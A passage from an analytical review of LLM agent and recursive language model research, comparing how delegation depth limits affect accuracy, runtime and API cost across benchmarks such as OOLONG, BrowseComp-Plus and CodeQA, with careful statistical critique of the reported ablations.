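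The paper has no depth ablation, so its experiments don't show whether THREAD would have done worse with one permitted level than with two. Its only ablation removes the named variables, which lowered GPT-3.5's scores slightly and Llama-3-8b's by more.

On ALFWorld, ADaPT raised the success rate by 28.4 points with GPT-3.5 and by only 3.7 points with the stronger GPT-4. This is partly because GPT-4 had less room to improve, but ADaPT also eliminated a smaller share of its failures, 29% compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

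### Later agents that did not vary the cap

ADaPT's advantage did not carry over to every new environment. In *ReCAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted it to Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where recipes take between 10 and 82 steps. They are a different group from the developers of RLMs. With GPT-4o, ADaPT completed 40% of the runs in which every action finishes instantly, and ReAct completed 38%. When some actions took time, so that the agent had to do other work while food cooked, ADaPT completed 14% and ReAct 24%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to ADaPT's separate contexts, which scatter information that the steps need to share. ADaPT competes with their own method, and they may not have implemented it as well as possible, but their explanation is plausible for a kitchen where two steps can need the same chopping board.

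In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a tree of agents did much better than a flat agent, except with a small model. Each agent in the tree could either act or hand subgoals to new agents, without waiting for a failure. On 100 household tasks with the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, ReAcTree reached all the goals in 61% of tasks and the flat agent, ReAct, in 31%. Both systems could look up past examples and the last known location of objects. Without those aids, ReAcTree scored 31% and ReAct 13% with the 72B model, but with the 7B version ReAcTree scored 2% and ReAct 7%. Choi and colleagues think the smaller model could not follow the long example it was given, which contained several levels of subgoals.

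They tested different ways of combining subgoals, but not different depths. An agent in their system can run subgoals in sequence, where all must succeed, or as fallbacks, where the next is tried only if the last one failed. These correspond to ADaPT's AND and OR. Allowing only sequences lowered success by 10 to 23 points across four models. For example, an agent that fails to find wine in the kitchen needs to be able to try the bedroom. Some of the benefit of a tree therefore comes from being able to continue after a branch fails, so comparing a tree with a flat agent overstates the benefit of splitting the task.

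*ROMA* (2026) presents a general framework with a component, the Atomizer, that decides whether to split a task before the system attempts it. Using the model GLM-4.6, the framework scored 9.9% higher than Kimi-Researcher, a specially trained research agent, on questions with conflicting web evidence. The two systems use different models and training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

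*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest successor to TextCraft. The researchers generated artificial crafting recipes nested two to nine deep and trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on recipes nested four to six deep. One version could delegate to copies of itself and the other had to work alone. On recipes nested seven to nine deep, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%. Every task fit in the context window, so the single agent did not fail for lack of space.

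This is some of the best evidence that many levels can be useful when the task is deeply nested. The agent could use up to 12 levels at test time, twice the limit in training, and successful runs went as deep as 10. But Gandhi and colleagues compared extensive delegation only with none. They did not test caps of one, two or three, so the experiment does not show how much each level contributed. On the hardest tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took an average of 694 steps, compared with 252 for the single agent, but finished in less than half the time because its copies could work in parallel.

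### Two later depth ablations

ReCAP includes an ablation of recursion depth on a single recipe, a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato, which takes at least 23 steps. The agent writes a list of subtasks, completes the first, then revises the rest. If a subtask is too large for one action, the agent writes another list for it. The success rate was 0% with a limit of two levels, 10% with three, 60% with four, 70% with five and 80% with no limit.

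These figures support depth less strongly than they appear to. All the levels share one conversation, so a new level adds a more detailed plan without giving the model a fresh context. The paper doesn't define how it counts levels, and its trees include single actions, so the numbers can't be confidently converted to delegation levels. The trees that the unlimited system built for this recipe averaged only 3.4 levels deep. If the ablation counts levels the same way, limits of four and five would rarely have mattered. The scores are also consistent with 20 runs per version, in which case 60%, 70% and 80% would be 12, 14 and 16 successes, too close to tell apart.

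The drop at two and three levels is real, but it may have another cause. ReAct, which never splits tasks, averaged 63% with GPT-4o on three recipes including this one, so a version of ReCAP that scores zero does far worse than an agent with no hierarchy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say they rewrote the worked example in the prompt for two other altered versions of the system, but mention no such change for the depth-limited ones. The model may have been following an example that its depth limit didn't allow it to complete.

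*When to Use Subagents* reports the most systematic ablation. Its system, SAIGE, looks for points where a task can be split in two with only one piece of information passing between the halves, and starts a new agent there. The experiments used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two benchmarks. Deep Research Bench II grades research reports against criteria taken from expert reports, and AgentIF-OneDay grades everyday assistant tasks. The ablation varied the permitted depth and the total number of agents.

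| Agents allowed | Research: 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | Everyday: 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.0 | 54.1 | – | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
| 4 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

A single agent scored 51.5 on the research tasks and 53.6 on the everyday tasks, so one level was a clear improvement, especially on the everyday tasks. Allowing a second level lowered the score in all eight comparisons. Allowing a third lowered it again in four of six comparisons and raised it by less than half a point in the other two. Some of the differences on the research tasks are small enough to be noise, but noise is unlikely to have lowered all eight scores. Deeper runs also used more tokens in most cases. With four agents, the everyday tasks took 185 million input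 tokens at one level and 261 million at two.

The limit on agents complicates the result because every agent created lower down leaves one fewer for the root to use directly. The limit includes the root, so four agents can reach three levels only as a chain with one agent at each level. Even six agents are less than half of the 13 needed for a two-level tree with three parts per split. The ablation therefore tests whether a small team should be deep or wide, and finds that wide teams do better. It can't show how adding a second level would affect the score if the first level kept all its agents. Allowing more agents doesn't seem to solve the problem, though, since at one level the everyday score fell from 71.8 with four agents to 64.0 with six.

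The tasks may also have had little left to split after the first level. The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 natural cutting points, enough for three or four parts, which one level can handle. On more tightly connected work, even one level of splitting did not help. On Terminal Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the single agent completed 76.7%, SAIGE 75.5%, and TDAG, also restricted to one level, 71.5%. TDAG's scores on the research and everyday tasks also generally fell when it was allowed more agents or more levels.

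SAIGE and TDAG split a task without first testing whether a single agent would fail. A further level can therefore damage runs that were going well, whereas in ADaPT it mostly affects runs that have already failed. The newer systems also start from a far more capable single agent, which leaves fewer failures for splitting to repair. None of these experiments varies both the splitting rule and the permitted depth, so they can't separate the two explanations. Testing ADaPT's rule on a current model at one, two and three levels, with the same number of calls at each, would help considerably to separate them.

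## Depth experiments on very long inputs

A recursive language model (RLM) splits a task because there is too much to read, rather than because the task has too many steps, as with the agents in the previous section. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs with limits of zero, one, two and three delegation levels; earlier versions tested at most one. With GPT-5, scores on some tasks were better at higher limits, while Qwen3-Coder usually did best with one level or none. However, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and several changed sign when another group reran the step from zero levels to one.

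### How an RLM works

From the outside, an RLM behaves like an ordinary language model: it takes a prompt and returns a response. Inside, it follows a loop.

1. The system starts a REPL and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. It also adds a function that lets code call a model.
2. The root model receives a short description of the variable: its length, its opening characters and how to read parts of it. The prompt itself stays out of the root's context window.
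3. The root writes code, which might search for a word, print a passage or send pieces of the prompt to the model function.
4. The REPL runs the code and keeps the variables it creates. The root sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root marks something as its final answer. This can be a variable, in which case the system returns its value.

To compare the number of number questions and concept questions in an OOLONG list, a root might write something like this simplified code:

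```
lines  = prompt.splitlines()
labels = []
for start in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    batch   = lines[start : start + 100]
    labels += ask_model("Label each question", batch)
answer = labels.count("number") > labels.count("concept")
```

On a list of 3,000 lines, the root writes the loop once to make 30 sub-calls and never reads the lines or the labels. In systems such as THREAD, the parent must write each hand-off as text, so its output length limits how many sub-calls it can make. Returning the answer as a variable also removes the limit on the answer's length. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, code assembled a final answer of more than 10,000 pairs.

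The depth limit determines what the model function can do. With a limit of zero, there is no model function, so the root has to label the lines with keyword rules or print them and read them itself. With a limit of one, the function calls a plain model, which sees only the text that the code sends it. With higher limits, the function can also start a complete RLM.

### Accuracy at zero to three levels

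The table gives the scores from the May 2026 revision, with the best RLM score in each row in bold. CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus scores are percentages of correct answers. OOLONG gives partial credit for counting errors, so a count off by one earns 0.75 points and a count off by two earns 0.56. OOLONG-Pairs uses F1. An asterisk means some or all of the inputs did not fit in the plain model's context window.

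| Model and benchmark | Plain model | 0 levels | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0* | 58.0 | 62.0 | **66.0** | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 88.0 | 91.3 | **92.0** | **92.0** |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | **58.0** |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | **76.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0* | **66.0** | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
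| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | **68.7** |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | **48.0** | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | **23.1** | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 scores highest with a recursion depth limit of two on CodeQA, two or three (tied) on BrowseComp-Plus, and three on both OOLONG tasks. Qwen3-Coder scores highest with a limit of zero on CodeQA, one on both OOLONG tasks, and three on BrowseComp-Plus. Taken at face value, these results mean the best limit ranges from zero to three, depending on the model and the task.

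### Which differences are larger than noise

If every task is scored right or wrong, a score *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). OOLONG has 50 tasks, so the standard error is 7.0 percentage points at a score of 56%. BrowseComp-Plus has 150, so it is 2.2 points at 92% and 4.1 points at 45%. The difference between two scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, which is roughly 10 points on OOLONG and on CodeQA, which also has 50 tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, it is 3 to 4 points for GPT-5 and 6 points for Qwen3-Coder.

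These three benchmarks contain 18 steps from one limit to the next, nine for each model. Only three of the steps are larger than two standard errors:

- Qwen3-Coder gained 23.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus between one level and two (4.2 standard errors).
- Qwen3-Coder lost 22 points on OOLONG between one level and two (2.3 standard errors).
- GPT-5 gained 20 points on OOLONG between zero levels and one (2.0 standard errors).

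Chance alone would produce about one difference that large among 18 comparisons, so only the first is secure. One change over several levels may also be real, since Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score fell at every step, by 22 points in total, or 2.3 standard errors. Because the tasks were the same at every depth limit, comparing results question by question would be more sensitive than these estimates, but the paper gives only averages.

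OOLONG-Pairs results are harder to judge because the benchmark has only 20 queries and the paper doesn't report how much F1 varies between them. The standard error of a score of 58 could be as large as 11 points. Even in that worst case, GPT-5's rise from 43.9 with no levels of recursion to 76.0 with three is 2.2 standard errors of the difference. The rise after the first level, from 58 to 76, could be as little as 1.2 standard errors.

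That 18-point rise is also the only large improvement GPT-5 showed when allowed more than one level of recursion. On other benchmarks, raising the limit from one to three changed its results little. It got one more answer right out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus, scored 2 points higher on OOLONG, and got two fewer answers right on CodeQA.

### How much of the input a task needs

Zhang and colleagues argue that sub-calls help most when the answer depends on a large share of the input. GPT-5's scores fit this well. Its score rose by 4 points from zero levels of recursion to the best depth limit on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents out of 1,000 matter, and by 8 on CodeQA, where a fixed number of files do. The gain was 22 points on OOLONG, where nearly every line matters, and 32 on OOLONG-Pairs, where nearly every pair of entries does. Picking the best of three noisy scores exaggerates all four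 gains but has no obvious effect on their order.

Length alone can't explain the order. OOLONG-Pairs has the shortest inputs in the table, at 32,000 tokens, and BrowseComp-Plus has the longest.

One of the published runs shows why delegation adds little to a search task. The question asked who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 searched the 1,000 documents for dish names and words such as "festival", and found a promising article. It sent the article to a sub-call, which returned the winner's name, and then made two more sub-calls to check the answer. Before the first sub-call, ordinary code had already reduced 8.3 million tokens to one article, which the root model could have read directly. In a smaller test on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the RLM answered 100% with sub-calls and 90% without.

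Keyword matching is unreliable on OOLONG because no keyword consistently separates a question about a person from one about a place. Zhang and colleagues observed that Qwen3-Coder used sub-calls to label the lines, but fell back on keyword rules when sub-calls were unavailable.

This explains why the first level of recursion would help, but not why the second or third would, since none of the 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries requires them. If GPT-5 really did gain from the deeper limits, the most likely reason is better labelling. For instance, a sub-call with its own REPL could divide its batch again or check its labels before returning them.

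Qwen3-Coder doesn't fit the pattern. Its largest gain was on BrowseComp-Plus, the task that needs the smallest share of its input, and the entire gain came with the second level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's poor results at higher limits to syntax errors, which nested sessions repeat, but those errors would be expected to lower its BrowseComp-Plus score too. A sub-call with a REPL can search a batch of documents instead of reading it straight through, which may help a model whose first searches miss the right document, though the experiments don't test this.

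### What else changes with the limit

Besides the permitted depth, three other things vary or remain unknown in this ablation.

First, GPT-5's sub-calls go to the weaker GPT-5-mini, so the second and third levels give a REPL and the option of delegating further to GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5. The scores therefore don't measure how GPT-5 would perform with copies of itself, and they may understate the value of delegation for a strong model.

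The prompt also changes with depth, including between zero levels and one. The zero-level prompt contains a worked example of a keyword search. The one-level prompt instead urges the model to use sub-calls as much as possible, and its examples split a text into chunks and ask questions about each one. A root without sub-calls that relies on keywords is partly following its instructions. Some of GPT-5's 20-point gain on OOLONG may therefore come from better instructions for going through the text.

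The paper doesn't report how deep the runs went at the higher limits, but its scores and costs give some hints. On BrowseComp-Plus, scores at limits of two and three differ by at most one question for either model, as they would if hardly any run reached the third level. On OOLONG-Pairs, the average cost of a GPT-5 run was almost the same at all three limits, which makes heavy use of nested sessions unlikely. By contrast, when the limit went from one to two, Qwen3-Coder's score rose by more than 20 points on one benchmark and fell by more than 20 on another. If those changes are real, the higher limit affected the model's behavior, through either the nested sessions or the longer prompt.

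### A rerun with and without sub-calls

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between zero levels of recursion and one with the same two models, again using GPT-5-mini for GPT-5's sub-calls. The table shows how many points the first level added in each study.

| Model and study | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
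| GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues | +4.0 | +3.3 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5, Alizadeh and colleagues | −5.7 | −3.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues | −10.0 | −1.3 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Alizadeh and colleagues | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.6 |

The effect of the first level changed sign for both models on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. The first level helped every time only on OOLONG, by about 8 points on average. That agrees with the argument about how much of the input a task needs, but the gain is much smaller than the 20 points GPT-5 gained in the first study. Most of the difference between the two studies comes from the zero-level system, which scored 36.0 on OOLONG in the first study and 50.5 in the second. The one-level system scored 56.0 and 53.0.

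The rerun by Alizadeh and colleagues may be more precise than the original experiment. Its score of 59.8% is impossible on a single pass through 50 multiple-choice questions, where every score is a multiple of 2%, but all four of its RLM scores on CodeQA are consistent with averages over eight passes. Alizadeh and colleagues also sampled eight attempts for a method of their own. If they did average eight runs, chance variation between runs affects their figures less, although the figures still depend on the same few questions.

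They also capped each attempt at 30 rounds of code. A cap like this can put a system without sub-calls at a disadvantage, because it has to do all the reading itself. *Realize What Matters*, a 2026 study of reasoning over large document collections, raised the limit to 60 rounds for a code-writing agent that held the documents in its programming environment, because the agent often needed more than 20 on one benchmark.

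Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of an RLM's gains. Part of their evidence comes from SRLM, the method just mentioned, which can run with or without sub-calls. It makes eight attempts in parallel, keeps those that reach the most common answer, and then picks the one that best combines high stated confidence with short reasoning. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, SRLM scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG. The ordinary RLM with sub-calls scored 59.5, 86.0 and 53.0 on the same benchmarks.

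This comparison is between eight attempts without delegation and one attempt with it. Both take about the same time because the eight run in parallel, but they use different amounts of computation. The comparison shows that choosing among several attempts is a good use of extra calls, perhaps a better one than delegating. It doesn't show that delegation is useless, and SRLM itself scored higher on OOLONG with sub-calls than without, by 4.8 points with GPT-5 and 5.9 with Qwen3-Coder.

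In the rerun, sub-calls helped Qwen3-Coder on all three benchmarks but helped GPT-5 only on OOLONG. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a model already strong at long inputs has less need to delegate. That may be right, and it would fit the theory that one level of recursion hurts on tasks a model handles well alone. But GPT-5 was delegating to a weaker model, which could also explain the pattern. Testing GPT-5 with sub-calls to itself would distinguish the two explanations.

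The two groups also disagree about shorter inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that an RLM with one level consistently beat plain GPT-5 on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues found that RLMs often did worse than the plain model below 131,000 tokens. They tested OOLONG and all of LongBench-v2, which includes long dialogues and documents as well as code. The RLM was less useful on dialogues and documents than on code and structured data. In both groups' tests, the RLM adds the REPL and the sub-calls together, so neither comparison shows which one causes the difference in accuracy.

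### Sub-calls or access through code?

Zhang and colleagues' baselines can be used to roughly separate the effect of sub-calls from the effect of keeping the prompt outside the context window. They tested CodeAct, an agent that writes and runs code but has the whole prompt in its context window, with and without a sub-call function. Together with the RLM at recursion depths zero and one, this gives all four combinations, shown here for GPT-5.

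| Where the prompt is | Sub-calls | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context window | No | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| In the context window | Yes | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| In a variable | No | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| In a variable | Yes | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On OOLONG, neither change did much alone, but together they added 18 points. This may be because sub-calls are not much use on a long list without access to the entire input variable. A CodeAct agent can send a sub-call only the text it copies into its own code, whereas an RLM can loop over the whole variable.

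However, this conclusion depends heavily on the score of 36.0. If the rerun's scores replace the two RLM scores, moving the prompt into a variable adds 12.5 points without any sub-calls, and the sub-calls add only 2.5 more. The systems also have different instructions. Based on the table, it is plausible that sub-calls and variables work best together, but the data aren't enough to determine how much of the gain comes from each.

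The benefit of keeping the input out of the prompt is much clearer when the input doesn't fit in the context window. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, with GPT-5. Moving the input from the prompt to a file raised its score from 18 to 64 on CodeQA and from 0 to 94 on BrowseComp-Plus, about as high as the best RLM. On OOLONG-Pairs, the file hardly helped, and OpenCode scored 4.8 with it.

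Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* that a coding agent could beat an RLM. They tested GPT-5 on about 200 questions from each of several benchmarks, running it either as an RLM or through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex received the text as a file and was not told to delegate.

| System, all with GPT-5 | OOLONG, synthetic | OOLONG, real | LongBench-v2 |
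|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 |
| RLM | 64.4 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| Codex | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 |

The synthetic part of OOLONG contains the kind of list described earlier, but from a wider range of datasets, and the real part consists of transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The standard error of a difference is between 4 and 5 points, so only Codex's lead on the transcripts is clearly larger than noise. For inputs over 200,000 tokens, Cao and colleagues gave the plain model overlapping windows and had it combine the answers, so even the plain model used what amounts to a fixed one-level split.

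Codex did well on the synthetic questions with crude methods. When asked which user had the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 unlabelled sentence pairs, it wrote rules that looked for words such as "no" and "never", inspected the results and added more rules. Zhang and colleagues treat such keyword rules as a poor substitute that a model falls back on without sub-calls, but here an agent that used them scored at least as well as an RLM. However, Codex has different tools and instructions, and its developers built it for this style of work, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of good access to the text than for the effect of removing sub-calls.

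*Recursive Agent Harnesses* tests the opposite change, adding delegation to a coding agent. The parent agent writes a script that starts many subagents, each with its own files, search tools and ability to run code. With GPT-5 at every level, this system scored 81.4 on synthetic OOLONG questions. The researchers reported a gain of 9.6 points (95% interval 4.2 to 14.8) over the 71.8 that Cao and colleagues had published for Codex.

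That interval is too narrow because it treats the Codex score as exact. The inputs average 629,000 tokens in one study and 536,000 in the other, so the two samples probably differ. Still, the result suggests that delegation can help a capable coding agent when thousands of entries need individual judgment.

The researchers say they beat the RLM because an RLM can't run code. But an RLM's root works almost entirely by running code. Only the sub-calls can't, and only when the RLM is limited to one level, because a second level gives them a REPL. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding that level raised GPT-5's OOLONG score by only half a point. Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini for the subagents may matter more than the tools they have.

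Sub-calls may also help when the model doesn't have to organise them. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent that applies a model to each piece of the input in a loop run by the surrounding software rather than by code the model writes. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the agent scored higher than Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. The agent also compresses old messages in a new way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, but it does suggest that a fixed one-level split can be competitive on this kind of task.

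In *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, the AI company Prime Intellect (2026) came closest to isolating the step that needs a model. It ran GPT-5-mini as an RLM with exactly one level on 50 prompts from each of three versions of OOLONG. When the prompt included the labels, the RLM made no sub-calls, counted the labels with code, and got perfect scores at every length. Without the labels, it did worse than the plain model on synthetic data, and worse still when advised to rely on sub-calls.

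On the game transcripts, Prime Intellect's RLM scored far higher than the plain model. Cao and colleagues found almost no such advantage with GPT-5, probably in part because the baselines differed. Prime Intellect's plain model got no credit for prompts that were too long for it, while Cao and colleagues' plain model could read such prompts in windows. Prime Intellect didn't test a zero-level version, so its results don't show whether the sub-calls or the REPL produced the lead.

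These follow-up studies cover several newer models, but nearly all compare whole systems or test only the first level. Wang is the exception, and found that raising the depth limit from one level to two lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on OOLONG.

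## An independent replication, and what a second level costs

Wang concludes in a March 2026 replication that a second level of recursion "breaks current models". Scores fall at the second level, but chance could easily produce drops of that size, and neither task needs a second level. The evidence that deeper runs take longer is stronger. Whether they also cost more depends on the model and the task.

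### Wang's scores

Wang ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, as plain models and as RLMs with one or two levels. The tasks were the first 20 S-NIAH prompts and the first 20 OOLONG questions with inputs of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. Because of API costs, Wang ran each condition only once.

| Model and benchmark | Plain model | 1 level | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, S-NIAH | 100 | 85 | 70 |
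| Kimi, S-NIAH | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek, OOLONG | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

Wang did no significance tests, but argues that the effects are large enough not to need them, citing DeepSeek's fall from 100 to 70 on S-NIAH. That fall combines the effects of the REPL, the first level and the second. The second level accounts for only the drop from 85 to 70, or from 17 correct answers to 14.

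Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this extreme if the two conditions were equally good. That probability is about 0.45 for the second level alone (17 against 14 correct out of 20) and about 0.02 for the whole fall (20 against 14). A paired test would be more appropriate because both conditions used the same 20 prompts, but it leads to the same conclusion, giving at least 0.25 for the second level and 0.03 for the whole fall. DeepSeek would have had to drop from 17 correct answers to 10 for Fisher's test to reach the usual 5% threshold.

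The OOLONG drops are even weaker evidence. At the second level, DeepSeek's score fell 8.4 points and Kimi's fell 5 points, or one question, but the standard error of each difference is about 15 points. Kimi's drop of 26.6 points from the plain model to one level is about two standard errors, so the RLM probably hurt Kimi's accuracy on these inputs. It is unclear whether the second level reduced it further.

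### A baseline of zero

Some of DeepSeek's gain from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG with the first level of recursion reflects better formatting. Wang inspected the plain model's responses and found that they contained the answers, but inside long explanations instead of in the required form, so they scored zero. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from formatting.

Kimi had a similar problem with its RLM runs, which all failed at first because the software that extracts answers couldn't handle the markers around the model's reasoning. Wang fixed this by removing the reasoning before extraction, but did not make a similar fix for DeepSeek's plain answers, so the two models' baselines don't measure the same thing.

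Wang also gives a scoring formula that awards 0.25 points for a count that is off by one, whereas other RLM studies award 0.75. The formula can't produce a score of 42.1 or 86.6 on 20 questions, but the usual rule can. For example, eight correct answers and one count off by three give 42.1. The formula is probably a mistake in the write-up, so Wang's scores should be on the same scale as those in the other studies.

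### Agreement with the original experiments

The two studies agree best on OOLONG. When Zhang and colleagues went from one level of recursion to two, GPT-5's score barely changed (+0.5 points) and Qwen3-Coder's fell by 22 points. The two open-weight models Wang tested also got worse, by 8.4 and 5 points. However, Wang's samples are too small to add much evidence. The average drop across the three open-weight models, weighted by precision, is about 15 points, or 2.2 standard errors, compared with 2.3 standard errors for Qwen3-Coder alone.

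Kimi's poor results as an RLM also fit earlier findings. Zhang and colleagues saw RLMs consistently outperform plain GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens, and Alizadeh and colleagues often saw a disadvantage below 131,000. All of Wang's OOLONG inputs were below 131,000 tokens, and some may have been tiny. In one logged answer, DeepSeek counts four abbreviations and three entities, which suggests a list of a few dozen lines at most, short enough for a model to read in one go.

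The studies differ on S-NIAH. GPT-5 did about equally well with and without an RLM, while Wang's two models lost 10 and 15 points at the first level of recursion. Wang's models might have lost points because they are weaker than GPT-5, but neither loss is statistically significant.

The choice of tasks is a larger difference. Wang tested S-NIAH, which needs no delegation, and OOLONG, which needs one level, but not BrowseComp-Plus, where Qwen3-Coder gained 23.3 points from the second level, or OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 may have gained from both deeper limits. The BrowseComp-Plus gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and it contradicts the idea that a second level breaks models in general. Wang's results support the narrower claim that a second level is unlikely to help on tasks that one level can already handle.

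### Why deeper runs take so long

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds on an S-NIAH prompt as a plain model, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion and 344.5 seconds with two. Kimi's slowest condition also used two levels and averaged 545.5 seconds. Three points can't establish the exponential growth Wang describes, and adding the first level multiplied DeepSeek's time by about 25, compared with about 4 for the second. Adding the first level also meant switching to a REPL, so the first increase includes the effect of both changes.

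DeepSeek's token use fell over the same step, from 25,200 with one level to 20,100 with two. Wang attributes this to some runs crashing early and others getting stuck in chains of sub-calls that took a long time but processed little text. The mix of tokens may matter too. A model reads its input in bulk but writes its output one token at a time, so a run that reads less and writes more can take longer even though it uses fewer tokens. Wang doesn't say whether the totals include calls made inside nested sessions.

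Much of the delay depends on whether calls run one after another or in parallel. Suppose each call does 10 seconds of its own work and splits its task into three parts.

| Levels | Calls | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 4 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 13 | 130 seconds | 30 seconds |

Calls run in sequence take the combined time of every call in the tree, while running them in parallel cuts this to the time of the slowest path through the tree. The number of tokens, and so the bill, is the same either way.

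Zhang and colleagues, whose software Wang used, ran all their calls in sequence. They report that their slowest runs took extremely long, mainly because of this, and that a time limit could stop such runs. Their detailed runtimes cover only zero and one levels of recursion. Sequential calls also slowed a hobby replication by Patel (2026), in *Recursive Language Models on Commodity Hardware*, where one question took about 60 seconds with one level of recursion and 15 seconds with none.

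Parallel calls save time only when the parts are independent. They sped up the crafting agents trained by Gandhi and colleagues. But on DeepDive, a benchmark of research questions, recursive agents took 18 times as long as a single agent on the questions that both solved, presumably because one search often depends on the result of another. The recursive agents solved many more questions overall, but they went to an average maximum depth of 2.9 even on questions a single agent could solve, so much of the extra time on those questions was probably unnecessary.

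### What a run costs in money

The May 2026 revision by Zhang and colleagues gives the average API cost of a task at each depth limit, in dollars:

| Model and benchmark | 0 levels | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
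| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 0.18 | 0.92 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 1.77 | 1.02 | 1.61 | 1.67 |

GPT-5's costs don't rise steadily with depth. On OOLONG, the average jumps to $1.10, but the standard deviation is $3.25, so a few very expensive runs must have raised the average. For example, 48 runs at $0.44 and two at $17 would give the same average and standard deviation. In that case, a typical run would have cost about the same as with one level. The figure for three levels may be an error, since its average and standard deviation ($0.51 and $0.54) are identical to those for BrowseComp-Plus.

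Expensive outliers are common in RLMs. Zhang and colleagues found that, with one level of recursion, the median RLM run cost less than the median plain GPT-5 or Qwen3-Coder run, but the average cost was higher because some runs kept going without finding an answer. A spending limit on each run might therefore save more money than a lower depth limit.

GPT-5's clearest cost change at the second level was on BrowseComp-Plus, where the average cost fell from $0.99 to $0.55, a drop of nearly four standard errors, with no loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that a sub-call with its own REPL can search a batch of documents with code, which costs less than reading them all. GPT-5's sub-calls also go to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so delegating work from the root can reduce the total cost.

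Costs follow a more regular pattern with Qwen3-Coder, which uses the same model throughout. Adding a second level raised its average cost on all four benchmarks, by 25% to 104%. Adding a third had little consistent effect, which would make sense if few runs used it.

Whether the second level was worth the money depends on the task. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy rose faster than its cost, so the cost per correct answer fell from $1.88 to $1.54. On OOLONG, its score fell while its cost rose, and the cost per point scored (a fully correct answer earns one point) went from $1.27 to $3.96.

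### Levels, agents and nesting

In theory, splitting a task can save tokens. An agent normally rereads its whole history at every step, so a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens reads about 5 million tokens. Two agents that do 50 steps each would together read about 2.5 million. *When to Use Subagents* includes a proof that splitting a task never increases the number of tokens read if only one piece of information passes between the parts. Repeating the split doesn't increase it either. The proof assumes that the right split is known in advance and that nothing compresses the history.

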